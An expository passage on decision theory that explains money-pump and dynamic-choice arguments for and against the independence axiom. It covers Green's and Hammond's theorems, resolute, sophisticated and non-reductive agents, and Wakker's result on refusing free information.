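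The same tree works for Ellsberg's urn. Someone who gets Gamble 1 after heads and Gamble 4 after tails has an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball, and so does someone who gets Gamble 2 after heads and Gamble 3 after tails. A person who pays for the gamble with known odds whichever way the coin lands therefore does not improve their chance of winning.

The swaps leave the agent with worse odds, but not necessarily a worse outcome in every state. If the coin lands heads and one of tickets 2 to 11 comes up, the agent wins $1M less the fee, where the free plan would have paid $5M. If it lands tails and one of those tickets comes up, the two prizes are reversed. Anyone who sells the agent these swaps therefore collects a fee but takes on a gamble, and makes a reliable profit only over many customers.

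Looking ahead does not help the agent in this tree, because it makes no decision before the coin lands. To refuse the fee after heads, it would have to give weight to what it would have done after tails, which an agent with separable choices does not do.

### Paying twice for the same lottery

An exploiter can make a naive violator lose in every state by charging it for a swap and then charging it again to reverse the swap. Suppose the Allais agent holds Gamble 2. With Savage's 100 tickets, it receives $1M if the ticket drawn is above 11, and lottery B, the 10/11 chance of $5M, if the ticket is one of the first 11.

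Before anyone draws a ticket, the exploiter offers to replace B with a sure $1M for a fee of 0.001 in utility. If the agent accepts, it will have $1M whatever happens, which is worth 1 − 0.001 = 0.999 to it after the fee. It values Gamble 2 at only 0.9901, so it accepts.

The exploiter then reveals whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, the agent keeps its $1M but has paid 0.001 for nothing, since Gamble 2 would also have given it $1M. If the ticket is one of the first 11, the exploiter offers B back for another 0.001. The 89 tickets that made the agent cautious have been ruled out, so it now values B at about 1.653 and the sure $1M at only 1, and it pays again. It ends up with the lottery it would have held if it had refused both offers, but 0.002 poorer.

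| Ticket drawn | Utility if it refuses both offers | Utility if it accepts both offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.002 |
| 2 to 11 | 2 | 1.998 |
| 12 to 100 | 1 | 0.999 |

The fees could be much higher. The agent would pay almost 0.0099 for the first swap, the difference between its values for Gambles 1 and 2. For the swap back it would pay up to about 0.65, nearly two thirds of the utility difference between $1M and nothing. But the exploiter can do this only once with each lottery, because after the draw has ruled out the 89 tickets, nothing else would make the agent change its mind again.

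### Green's result

Economists had long repeated that anyone who violates independence could be led to "make book against himself", which means accepting a set of bets that loses money overall. In *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, the economist Jerry Green (1987) remarked that apparently nobody had written the argument down, and he worked out when it holds.

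Green imagined an outsider who knows the agent's preferences. The outsider can let the agent's lottery play out in stages and, at each stage, offer to exchange what remains of it for another lottery. The agent accepts whenever it likes the new lottery at least as much as the one it holds. Green assumed that the agent's preferences are continuous and respect dominance. If they also satisfy independence, no series of such exchanges can leave the agent with a lottery that the original one dominates.

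If these agents violate independence, there is always some risky starting position from which the outsider can take money without risk. Green's proof generalizes the two-payment pump. For any violator of this kind, there are lotteries F and G that the agent considers equally good, and a third lottery H such that it prefers a mixture of G and H to the same mixture of F and H. The agent starts with the mixture containing F, and the outsider replaces F with G for a small fee. If the draw then leads to G rather than H, the outsider offers F back. The agent accepts because the fee has made G slightly worse than F. It has then lost money in some states without gaining any in the others.

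The result requires that the outsider can observe how the agent's original lottery turns out, a condition Green called important but usually unstated. In the pump on the Allais agent, the outsider has to give back the same B, which pays $5M on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1. If he could offer only a fresh lottery with the same odds, the agent would still end up with its original odds, less the fees. But in some states it would win $5M where its original lottery would have paid nothing, so it would be worse off only in the sense of Raiffa's tree.

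The agent must also start with a risk of the right kind. Green showed that when it starts with a sure amount of money, the outsider can bring it below that amount only if its preferences are not quasi-convex. Preferences are quasi-convex if the agent never ranks a mixture of two lotteries above both of them. The Allais agent's preferences are quasi-convex because it adds up squares of probabilities, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Mixing therefore never raises a lottery's value above that of the better component, so an outsider cannot lead the agent from a sure million to something that a sure million dominates.

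An agent that takes square roots where the Allais agent takes squares is more vulnerable. It values $1M for certain at 1 and a 1/4 chance of $5M at √(1/4) + √(1/4) = 1, but it values a 50-50 mixture of the two at √(5/8) + √(1/8), about 1.144. Suppose it owns a sure sum somewhat larger than $1M, with a utility of 1.14.

1. The outsider offers the mixture in exchange for the sure sum, and the agent accepts, since 1.144 is more than 1.14.
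2. A coin toss settles which part of the mixture the agent gets. It now has either $1M or a 1/4 chance of $5M, and each is worth 1 to it.
3. If it has the chance of $5M, the outsider offers $1M for it, and the agent accepts because the two are equally good.

In either case the agent finishes with $1M and has lost 0.14 in utility.

Green concluded that he had a strong argument for quasi-convexity but only a qualified one for independence. He thought exploitability was grounds for dismissing quasi-convex preferences only if there was reason to think that the dangerous starting positions actually occur. Most people own something risky, such as a house, so this condition gives violators limited protection. An exploiter must still find a violator who holds a suitable lottery and who judges each exchange as if no other offer would follow, as all of Green's agents do.

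### Hammond's theorem

In 1988, a year after Green, Peter Hammond published a theorem that involves no outsider or fees and does not even assume that the agent has preferences. In the paper's opening, which the philosopher Isaac Levi quotes, Hammond describes the hypothesis that people should value acts by their consequences as "almost unquestioned". He thought that taking this hypothesis seriously would resolve much of the controversy about independence.

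Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the theorem for trees in which all probabilities are known. He starts from a set of possible consequences and a behaviour norm, a rule that marks at least one move as acceptable at every choice node of every tree. The rule may mark several, for example when two moves are equally good.

Every tree then has a feasible set and a choice set. The feasible set contains every lottery over consequences that the agent could bring about by following some plan. Hammond describes each lottery only by its final probabilities, so the theorem assumes reduction. The choice set contains only the lotteries the agent can reach by acceptable moves. Hammond imposes three conditions.

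- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every finite tree that is logically possible, with any of the consequences at its end points and any positive probabilities at its chance nodes.
- Consistency in subtrees: at every choice node, the norm marks the same moves as acceptable whether one looks at the whole tree or only at a part of it that starts at that node or earlier. In symbols, β(T, n′) = β(T(n), n′), where β gives the acceptable moves, T is the whole tree, T(n) is the part that starts at node n, and n′ is any choice node in that part.
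- Consequentialism: if two trees have the same feasible set, they have the same choice set.

If a norm satisfies all three conditions, the choice set in every tree consists of the feasible lotteries that rank highest in a single complete and transitive preference ordering. This ordering also satisfies independence, meaning that for all lotteries X, Y and Z and every probability p above 0, X is at least as good as Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z. Conversely, an agent that picks the best feasible lottery in every tree according to such an ordering meets all three conditions.

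### How the proof works

Completeness follows almost at once, because for any two lotteries there is a tree in which the agent simply chooses between them, and the norm has to mark at least one as acceptable.

For transitivity, suppose the agent chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. If it faces all three lotteries at once, at least one must be acceptable. Suppose X is. The same decision can be split into two steps, so that the agent first either takes Y or moves on to a choice between X and Z. At that later node it takes Z, because consistency requires it to choose as if X and Z had always been its only options. It therefore never ends up with X. But the feasible set is still X, Y and Z, so by consequentialism X should still be in the choice set. The same contradiction arises if the acceptable lottery is Y or Z, so the agent cannot have this cycle of preferences. A similar argument rules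 out cycles that include indifference.

The proof of independence compares two trees. In one the agent chooses before chance moves, and in the other it chooses afterwards.

```
Choosing before chance moves

The agent chooses
 |-- X side: chance gives X with probability p, otherwise Z
 |-- Y side: chance gives Y with probability p, otherwise Z

Choosing after chance has moved

Chance moves
 |-- with probability 1 - p: Z
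 |-- with probability p: the agent chooses
       |-- X
       |-- Y
```

In the tree where the agent chooses first, it picks between pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z. Choosing the mixture with X is acceptable exactly when it is at least as good as the mixture with Y.

In the other tree, the agent may never get to choose. If it does, it chooses between X and Y alone, and by consistency it takes X exactly when X on its own is at least as good as Y. Planning to take X gives the overall lottery pX + (1 − p)Z, and planning to take Y gives pY + (1 − p)Z. The two trees therefore have the same feasible set, so by consequentialism they have the same choice set. The agent therefore accepts the mixture with X if and only if it accepts X alone, which is the independence axiom. The domain must be unrestricted so that it includes this pair of trees for every X, Y, Z and p.

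The Allais agent chooses differently in the two trees, although they offer exactly the same lotteries. Let X and Z each be a sure million and Y be lottery B, with p = 0.11. The agent takes the option with X if it chooses before the draw, but takes B if it chooses separably after the draw.

### What the conditions assume

Hammond's condition called "consequentialism" covers more than separability, although writers often use the word for separability alone. His consistency condition already amounts to separability, because it makes the agent choose at each node as if the tree began there. Consequentialism then makes the shape of the tree irrelevant. However many stages the tree has, the agent must end up with a lottery it would have picked in a single choice at the start, which requires both reduction and dynamic consistency. Independence therefore follows from dynamic consistency, separability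 and reduction together.

Hammond considered the consistency condition almost a tautology, because an agent that has reached a node faces only the rest of the tree. If an earlier recommendation conflicts with the one for what remains, the earlier one has no force. He allowed an exception when having made a resolution matters in itself. Keeping or breaking the resolution is then part of the consequences, so the tree should include it.

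Hammond also admitted that consequentialism becomes a tautology if "consequence" is defined broadly enough, and he wanted people to argue about which consequences are relevant. A defender of Allais's pattern can then argue that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is a different consequence from simply winning nothing, in which case the pattern no longer violates independence. But the unrestricted domain then includes trees that attach "nothing, after turning down a sure million" to a path on which nobody ever offered the million. Hammond replied that a complete theory should handle even entirely hypothetical problems, though it is not obvious that such a tree describes a possible problem.

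The probabilities must be positive because a choice that the agent has no chance of facing does not affect the overall lottery. From the start of the tree, any move there would be as good as any other. Consistency would carry this indifference over to the same choice on its own, and Hammond notes the trivial result that nothing would ever be regrettable. One can leave such branches out of single-person decisions. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* explains that game theory needs them, because testing an equilibrium means asking how players would respond to moves that should never happen. Hammond extended the theorem to these cases by giving such moves infinitely small probabilities.

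An agent can meet all three of Hammond's conditions without maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent choosing between lotteries over three consequences always prefers the one with the higher chance of the best consequence, however small the difference, and considers the chance of the second best only to break ties. Its preferences also satisfy independence, but no utility function represents them. To exclude such agents, Hammond added a form of continuity. If a move stays acceptable while the probabilities in a decision tree gradually change, it must still be acceptable when they reach their final values, as long as these are positive.

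Hammond's 1988 paper also covered events without known probabilities, for which his conditions lead to a version of the sure-thing principle that rules out Ellsberg's pattern as well. In his 2022 paper, Hammond builds on these results and describes a rational agent as one that avoids predictably regrettable consequences, meaning those caused by mistakes it could have foreseen and not by bad luck. He looks for these consequences in the decision trees, whereas Gilboa would ask people whether they regret violating an axiom. On Hammond's account, someone can therefore be irrational without ever regretting the violation.

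### Inconsistency without loss

By Hammond's theorem, an agent that violates independence must give up dynamic consistency, separability or reduction in some tree. This is a fault only if the agent is required to have all three, and it does not show that someone can take the agent's money. *On The Independence Axiom* similarly points out that the theorem gives sufficient conditions for independence, but it does not follow that an agent needs the axiom to be safe from exploitation. Soon after 1988, several authors defended agents that keep to their original plan or reject reduction.

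The two-payment pump already fails against an agent that gives up neither separability nor reduction, provided it looks ahead. Suppose the Allais agent is sophisticated and knows about both offers. It works backwards and predicts that if the ticket is one of the first 11, it will want B and pay to get it back. If it accepts the first offer, it will therefore not really have a sure million. It will have B less 0.002 on tickets 1 to 11 and $1M less 0.001 on the others. By its own formula this is worth

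−0.002 + 0.99² × 1.001 + 0.10² × 0.999 ≈ 0.9891,

compared with 0.9901 for keeping Gamble 2. It refuses the first offer. If the ticket then turns out to be one of the first 11, it already holds the lottery it wants and has no reason to trade.

Foresight protects the agent here because the agent can avoid the sequence for free by saying no at the start. Gustafsson later used a different sequence, in which saying no is not enough to protect the agent. Even in the original sequence, the agent does not get what it wanted most, a sure million that it could not later trade away. It would have paid up to 0.0099 for this before the draw, but the exploiter's offer leaves it free to trade, so it stays with Gamble 2.

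## Replies that keep an agent safe without the axiom, 1988 to 1990

An agent that violates the independence axiom must give up dynamic consistency, separability or reduction, and around 1990 each option had defenders. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen rejected separability, and Uzi Segal rejected reduction. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra kept both and gave up dynamic consistency, accepting that an agent sometimes cannot carry out the plan it likes best.

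### Counting the risks already borne

Raiffa and Hammond assumed that an agent at a choice node ignores everything that can no longer happen. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that this assumption applies to choices in stages the same separability that violators of the independence axiom reject. He thought an agent's attitude to a new risk may depend on the risks it has already run, just as someone's appetite for another slice of pizza depends on how many slices they have eaten. He described a risk that came to nothing as gone "in the sense of having been consumed", so it can still matter to later choices.

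His rule works as follows. Suppose an agent reaches a node with probability p, and would otherwise have received the lottery Z. At the node it prefers X to Y exactly when

V(pX + (1 − p)Z) > V(pY + (1 − p)Z),

where V is the function it used at the start. The agent made the same comparison when it formed its plan, so it has no reason to change its mind. If the part of the tree that did not happen also contained choices, Z has to include what the agent would have done there.

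In the two-payment pump, the Allais agent paid to replace lottery B with a sure million before the draw, and paid again to get B back when the ticket was one of the first 11. Under Machina's rule, the agent still counts the other 89 tickets, which would have paid $1M. Before fees, keeping the million is worth 1, while swapping it for B would restore Gamble 2, worth 0.9901, so the agent declines the second offer. It has paid one fee, but like an insurance premium, that fee gets it $1M instead of nothing on ticket 1. If the 89 tickets had paid nothing, the agent would have chosen B, which would have been worth 0.02, over the million, worth 0.0121.

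Machina used a story about a mother with one treat and two children to argue that such behaviour can be sensible. Etchart-Vincent (2002) retells it in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*. The mother does not mind whether Abigail or Benjamin gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them directly. The coin lands heads, so Abigail wins, and Benjamin asks for another toss. If the mother chose separably, she would agree, because she would still prefer a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She would agree again after every later toss, and nobody would ever get the treat. Instead, she tells Benjamin that he has had his chance.

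Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain that a second toss after heads would give the loser of the first toss an overall chance of three quarters and the winner only one quarter. The mother wanted equal chances, and she keeps them equal by accepting the first result.

The story supports the Allais agent less than it first appears to. The mother has a reason to remember the toss, because she owed Benjamin a fair chance. It is harder to say what the Allais agent gained from the 89 tickets once the draw had ruled them out. Bradley and Stefánsson make a similar distinction between the mother's problem and a staged version of Ellsberg's. They argue that a fair chance benefits people however the coin lands, but they find no comparable lasting benefit in having bet on known odds.

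One can also treat "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail simply gets the treat" as different outcomes, in which case the mother may not violate independence. The story is a counterexample to the axiom only if outcomes are distinguished solely by who gets the treat.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended agents that make much the same choices for a different reason. Machina's agent still prefers its plan when it arrives at a later node, so following the plan takes no effort. The resolute chooser in McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) may find the alternative more attractive when considered on its own, but follows the plan because it resolved to. Etchart-Vincent emphasises this difference, while Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* treats the two as the same kind of agent because they make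 the same choices.

McClennen compared three kinds of chooser in a problem based on the common ratio effect, with figures from Kahneman and Tversky.

```
The agent chooses
 |-- stops: 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1
 |-- goes on
      |-- 66% chance: nothing
      |-- 34% chance: the agent chooses
            |-- $2,400 for certain
            |-- $2,500 with probability 33/34, otherwise nothing
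```

If the agent is offered only the last two options, it prefers the certain $2,400. At the start, however, those options amount to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and the agent prefers the chance of $2,500. It also prefers that chance to stopping.

A naive chooser goes on, intending to gamble, but takes the $2,400 if it gets that far. Whatever happens, it ends up a dollar poorer than if it had stopped. A sophisticated chooser predicts this and stops. A resolute chooser goes on and gambles, which gives it the lottery it wanted most.

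According to *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, a pragmatic argument for independence has to show that violating the axiom makes agents do worse, by the standard of their own interests, than they could have. A resolute chooser avoids this loss by violating separability. McClennen concluded that none of the pragmatic arguments he examined establishes independence or the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive.

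This leaves the question of why an agent would stick to a plan when it finds another option more attractive. Etchart-Vincent reports that McClennen answers by treating the agent at different times as a group of selves that can cooperate. Resolute choice is feasible if both the earlier and the later self can expect to benefit from it. But the later self does not benefit in the problem above. If the 34 per cent event occurs, stopping would have given it $2,401 for certain, and it prefers even $2,400 to the gamble the plan requires.

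Critics have also doubted that deciding to be resolute is enough. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone will receive a large prize for sincerely intending, tonight, to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. By tomorrow they will have either won or lost the prize, so they will have no reason to drink. If they know this tonight, it is hard to see how they can form the intention. In reply, Etchart-Vincent cites the psychologist George Ainslie, who observed that people make private rules and keep them because each lapse would set a precedent. This explains how someone might resist an alcoholic drink every evening, but it is less helpful in explaining how they would stay resolute about a draw that happens only once.

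### A proof that following the best plan is safe

*On The Independence Axiom* puts the case for safety informally: an agent that never deviates from its plan gives a money pump nothing to work with. The claim can be made exact. Consider an agent that

- knows the whole decision tree, which has finitely many possible states, each with a known positive probability,
- ranks the available plans by their overall lotteries and carries out the one it ranks highest,
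- respects dominance in a strict sense: if one lottery gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize as another, and a better chance of reaching some level, the agent prefers it.

Such an agent never follows a dominated plan. To see why, suppose it carries out plan s even though another available plan, t, would have given a better outcome in every state.

1. For any level of prize, t reaches that level in every state in which s does. The chance of reaching it is therefore at least as high under t.
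2. Let m be the worst outcome that t can give. Plan t is certain to reach m. In the states where t gives exactly m, s gives something worse, so the chance that s reaches m is less than 1.
3. By strict dominance, the agent prefers the lottery of t to the lottery of s. But it carries out the plan it ranks highest, so it would not have followed s.

The proof does not use independence. It also covers money pumps, since a money-pumped agent always follows a dominated plan. It applies to the Allais agent because that agent meets the dominance condition.

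A safe agent can still pay some fees. In Raiffa's tree, where a coin decides which pair of Allais gambles the agent chooses from, the Allais agent's best plan is to pay for Gamble 1 after heads and take the free Gamble 3 after tails. This plan is worth about 0.308, compared with 0.305 for never paying and 0.304 for always paying. Paying only after heads gives the agent different odds from never paying, but paying in both cases does not.

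The example of Machina's mother shows why the dominance condition matters. She considers the two outcomes equally good, so a coin toss gives her no better chance of a good outcome than giving the treat to Abigail, yet she strictly prefers the toss. Suppose tossing the coin uses up a crumb of the treat. If the crumb is small enough, she still tosses, and the winner gets slightly less than the whole treat, which the mother could have given to either child. Judged by who gets how much, her plan was dominated, even though she followed it perfectly. Bradley and Stefánsson build a similar case with three people. They defend the choice by giving the fair chance a value of its own, so that it is part of what is gained for the loss.

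Another condition is that the agent can carry out the plan, which Gustafsson's later objections to resolute choice dispute. The agent also has to compare whole plans and, as Etchart-Vincent points out, cannot use backward induction to break the problem into small decisions. A tree with ten choice nodes and two options at each can have 1,024 plans.

### When offers come as a surprise

In *On The Independence Axiom*, an agent offered a trade midway replies that it has committed to a plan. This works if the plan already covers the offer. If it doesn't, a policy of always refusing would make the agent turn down even a free $10, which is itself a dominated choice. The agent therefore needs a way to judge new offers. Under Machina's rule, it compares the value of the whole lottery with and without the trade, including what it would have received in the branches that did not happen.

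With this rule, the two-payment pump fails even if both offers are surprises. Buying the sure million raises the value of the whole lottery from 0.9901 to 0.999, so the agent accepts. Swapping back would lower that value to 0.9891, so the agent refuses. More generally, no series of surprise offers can leave the agent worse off in every state. That would require it to be worse off throughout some branch in which it had accepted trades. But those trades would have lowered the value of the whole lottery, and the agent accepts only trades that raise it.

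Unexpected offers can still worsen the agent's odds. Suppose the Allais agent expects Gamble 2 after heads and Gamble 3 after tails. An exploiter secretly plans to offer it Gamble 1 after heads or Gamble 4 after tails, for the same 0.001 fee.

| What the agent does | Value before the toss |
|---|---|
| Refuses both offers | 0.3050 |
| Accepts only after heads | 0.3077 |
| Accepts only after tails | 0.3063 |
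| Accepts both offers | 0.3040 |

After heads, the agent assumes that it would have had the free Gamble 3 after tails, so it sees an improvement from 0.3050 to 0.3077 and accepts. After tails, it makes the corresponding assumption about heads and also accepts. It therefore pays whichever way the coin lands, and its odds before the toss are the same as when it started.

This is not a money pump in the standard sense, because the agent did not know what problem it faced. If it had expected both offers, it would have accepted only the one after heads. But the example shows that a violator that follows a plan is protected against Raiffa's trap only if it foresees what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. It also has to decide how far back to count its past risks, a question that came up again in later work on updateless agents.

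### Giving up reduction

An agent can instead keep separability and carry out its plans if it does not treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single draw with the same final probabilities. In the approach Segal developed, the agent starts with the last stage and replaces each lottery there with a sure outcome it considers equally good. It then values what remains as an ordinary lottery.

The Allais agent values B at about 1.653, so it would replace B with a sure sum of that utility, somewhere between $1M and $5M. We call this sum C. If the draw first settles whether the ticket is one of the first 11, and B is played only afterwards, Gamble 2 becomes an 11 per cent chance of C and an 89 per cent chance of $1M. Its value is

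1 + 0.11² × 0.653 ≈ 1.0079.

This is more than the value of a sure million, so the agent wants B both before and after the first stage. It therefore refuses the exploiter's first offer. If the agent faces Gamble 2 as a single draw, it still values the gamble at 0.9901 and prefers the sure million, as Allais's respondents did.

Etchart-Vincent credits this approach with "normative immunity", and notes that people often violate reduction in experiments. But the immunity does not cover choices between different ways of running the same draw. Suppose the agent can have Gamble 2 in two stages, or have the ticket revealed at once with a bonus of 0.01 in utility whatever the result. It values the single draw with the bonus at 1.0001, so it chooses the two stages and gives up the sure bonus. If it cares only about the prizes, it has followed a dominated plan. Suspense may be worth more to it than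 the bonus, but then suspense should be part of the outcome.

The approach also requires the agent to know where one stage ends and the next begins, which is often unclear outside a diagram. Most theorists kept reduction. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, a paper on games between agents who violate independence, notes that the earlier work it builds on, including Machina's and Karni and Safra's, all assumes reduction.

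### Sophisticated choice and its price

Karni and Safra modelled an agent that violates independence as a collection of agents, one at each choice node. Each chooses what is best by its own preferences, given what the later ones will do. Their choices together form what game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the model is a version of sophisticated choice.

A tree of the kind they used looks like this for the Allais agent:

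```
The agent chooses
 |-- stops: a sure sum worth 0.95
 |-- goes on: a fair coin lands
      |-- tails: $1M
      |-- heads: the agent chooses
            |-- $1M
            |-- a 3/4 chance of $5M
```

If the Allais agent goes on, it faces the same coin toss as before. Its best plan is to take the million either way, which is worth 1. But after heads it would gamble, and going on and then gambling is worth only 0.91, so the sophisticated chooser stops and takes 0.95. Karni and Safra thought it unreasonable for an agent to adopt a plan that it knows it will abandon, and called such a plan "self-deceiving".

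The sure sum is worse than $1M in every state, so the agent has followed a dominated plan if the best plan was available. McClennen's argument about cooperating selves works better here than in his own example, because both selves would gain from resolute choice. Even after heads, the later self would have $1M instead of the smaller sum. The disagreement is over whether the agent can count on itself to turn down the gamble. If it can, it does worse by stopping than by continuing, but if it can't, the best plan was never available and 0.95 is the most it could get.

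The example also shows that a sophisticated violator would give up utility to lose an option. It would give almost 0.05 to anyone who could prevent it from gambling after heads, because it could then go on and be sure of the million instead of stopping at 0.95. Etchart-Vincent doubts that such losses matter much in practice, since competition between exploiters should push their fees towards zero. Competition would reduce the loss but not remove it, and it would not help an agent that faces only one exploiter.

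Sophisticated choice has other drawbacks. According to Lotito, Machina objected that sophisticated choosers can behave differently in decision trees that offer the same possibilities, and that they may avoid free information. In 1990, Valentino Dardanoni constructed a case where sophisticated choice leaves the agent's successive selves worse off than naive choice does.

Reviewers disagree about which assumption this agent gives up. Lotito calls it dynamically consistent because it carries out the plan it adopts, and says it violates reduction instead, because it rejects a plan whose lottery it ranks highest. Etchart-Vincent says it violates dynamic consistency because the plan it adopts may not be the best one. Here, dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan judged best at the start, so Etchart-Vincent's description is the right one.

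### Seidenfeld's argument

In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that it is better to weaken expected utility theory by giving up completeness than by giving up independence. His argument relies on the principle that if an agent considers two options at a later choice node equally good, replacing one with the other should not change which plans are acceptable at the start.

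A sophisticated Allais agent can break this principle. Suppose it can take $1M for sure now or go on. If it goes on, it gets $1M with probability 89 per cent and otherwise chooses between $1M and B. It predicts that it would choose B, so going on is worth 0.9901 and it takes the $1M now. If we replace B at the later node with a sure sum C, which the agent considers exactly as good there, going on is worth 1.0079 and the agent goes on.

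An agent with incomplete preferences need not have this problem. Suppose it uses several utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only if every function ranks it higher. If every function gives two options the same expected utility, substituting one for the other in a mixture doesn't change the mixture's expected utility under any of them. The agent may still choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, because its utility functions can rank the gambles in each pair differently, which leaves it free to choose either one.

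An obvious objection is that the substitution principle assumes what Seidenfeld wanted to prove, since it resembles independence for indifference. According to Rabinowicz's *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Seidenfeld tried to avoid this objection by giving a separate proof of the principle in his reply to Hammond and McClennen. Rabinowicz criticised the argument in 1995, and the two continued the dispute in later papers.

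The argument does not affect every agent that violates the axiom. An agent that follows Machina's rule does not consider B and C equally good at the later node, because it compares the whole lotteries, worth 0.9901 and 1.0079. Segal's agent does, but it values continuing at 1.0079 in both cases. The principle is therefore a problem for the sophisticated chooser that keeps reduction, which is also the agent that pays to restrict its own options.

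Incomplete preferences may not be safer either. Hammond's theorem derives both completeness and independence, so anyone who accepts his conditions must accept both axioms. Gustafsson later defended the two axioms with money-pump arguments, which he considers equally compelling.

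## Refusing free information, and updating when probabilities are unknown

A sophisticated agent that violates independence will sometimes pay to lose an option. For the same reason, it will sometimes refuse free information that bears on its choice, even when there is no exploiter or series of trades. An expected-utility maximiser never does this.

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of this in 1967. Suppose an agent has to choose one option from a fixed list and can first learn which of several events has occurred. Without the information, it has to pick the same option a for every event, and the most it can expect is

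maxₐ Σ P(e) · EU(a | e),

where P(e) is the probability of event e, EU(a | e) is the expected utility of option a if e has occurred, and the sum runs over the events. With the information, it can pick the best option for each event, and it expects

Σ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e).

The second figure is never lower, because the informed agent could still pick the same option every time. It is higher whenever no single option is best for all the events. The theorem assumes that the information is free and does not change the agent's options or how much it values the prizes.

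The proof depends on expected utility being a weighted sum over the events, so that a better choice after one event always raises the total. An agent that violates independence doesn't value lotteries this way, so a choice that looks better after one event can make the whole lottery worse.

### Wakker's result

Peter Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988) showed that every violation of independence leads to a case in which the agent refuses free information. Suppose an agent prefers Y to X, but prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z. Before it chooses between the two mixtures, someone offers to tell it whether chance has led to Z. If it declines, it chooses the mixture with X. If it accepts and learns that chance has not led to Z, an agent that chooses separably compares X and Y on their own and takes Y. Accepting therefore amounts to choosing the mixture with Y,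 which it likes less, so it declines if it looks ahead.

For the Allais agent, let p = 0.11, let X and Z each be a sure $1M, and let Y be lottery B, which gives a 10/11 chance of $5M. The two mixtures are then Gambles 1 and 2. Someone has already drawn one of Savage's 100 tickets, and the agent may ask about it before choosing.

| What the agent learns first | Value if it chooses separably | Value if it is resolute |
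|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the ticket is above 11 | 0.9901 | 1 |
| The exact ticket | 1.01 | 1.01 |

An agent that chooses separably takes the sure million if it learns nothing, but switches to B if it learns that the ticket is one of the first 11. Listening therefore leaves it with Gamble 2 overall, and it would sacrifice up to 0.0099 in utility to avoid hearing whether the ticket is above 11. If it pays, it ends up with $1M less the fee in every state, when it could have had the full $1M by listening and taking the million anyway. As with other sophisticated choosers, its plan is dominated only if it could have carried out the better one.

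*The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, by the economist Edward Schlee (1991), shows that an agent that chooses separably and respects dominance never refuses information that removes all uncertainty. The last row of the table is an example. If the agent knows the exact ticket, it can take the best available prize in every state, and no option chosen in advance can beat that. The Allais agent takes $1M on ticket 1 and $5M on tickets 2 to 11, and would pay for the information that lets it do so. Schlee thought that this partly answered Wakker's objection. But the result doesn't cover partial information, which is what people mostly get in ordinary life. A weather forecast or a medical test, for example, usually rules out some possibilities and leaves others open.

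### Whether a resolute violator escapes

A resolute violator has no reason to refuse free information. After receiving it, the agent can still follow any plan it could have followed without it, and may also gain new ones, so its best plan is at least as good as before, however it values lotteries. In the Allais case, it accepts the information, takes the million anyway and loses nothing. Machina gave Wakker the same reply in defense of agents that count the risks they have already borne.

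Wakker anticipated this reply by assuming that the agent "simply has no way available" to fix its later choice in advance. His argument therefore applies only to violators that choose separably. He admitted that the argument could look circular. In a later reply to critics, he also conceded that there was something trivial in observing that an agent prefers, beforehand, to act on the preferences it has beforehand. The agent values staying ignorant only because it has no other way to commit to the sure million.

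Resolute choice still requires the agent to compare whole plans. In his comment on Wakker's paper, the business scholar Irving LaValle added that such an agent cannot safely end its decision tree at a convenient point, because a later risk may change how it ranks its present options. He concluded that its tree would have to reflect "all preference-relevant aspects of the future of the universe".

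The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that Wakker uses the same chance event to settle both mixtures. Suppose instead that a separate die settles each mixture, and that Z is the best of the three lotteries. An agent that can see both dice before choosing misses Z only if neither die gives it, which has probability p² instead of p. An agent that violates independence may well want that information. A violation therefore guarantees that the agent would refuse information in some situation, but not in every situation that looks similar.

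The economist David Kelsey, commenting alongside Sobel, questioned whether refusing information is irrational. Someone might decline a test for a gene that causes death at about 40 because they don't want to live with the knowledge until then. Wakker answered that if the knowledge changed neither the person's actions nor their utilities, they should be indifferent to the test. If living with the knowledge is unpleasant, that is part of the outcome. This answer seems right, and it means that ordinary reasons for avoiding bad news don't justify violating independence.

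### The Ellsberg urn after an announcement

So far the agent has known every probability. In Ellsberg's problem, it knows that 30 of the 90 balls in an urn are red, but not how the other 60 divide between black and yellow. One way to model the common choices is to give the agent a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent then judges each act by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised this rule in 1989. Isaac Levi called a closed, convex set of this kind a credal set, where "convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. If the agent knows all the odds, the set has one member and the rule reduces to expected utility. An agent that follows the rule therefore satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom for lotteries with known probabilities, but can violate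 Savage's counterpart to it, P2.

For the urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3, black anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the rest. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 under all of them, while a bet on black wins with probability 0 in the worst case. If both bets also pay on yellow, the worst case for red or yellow is 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. The worst case for black or yellow is 2/3, since those two colours always add up to 60 balls. The agent therefore bets on red in the first pair and on black or yellow in the second, which is Ellsberg's pattern.

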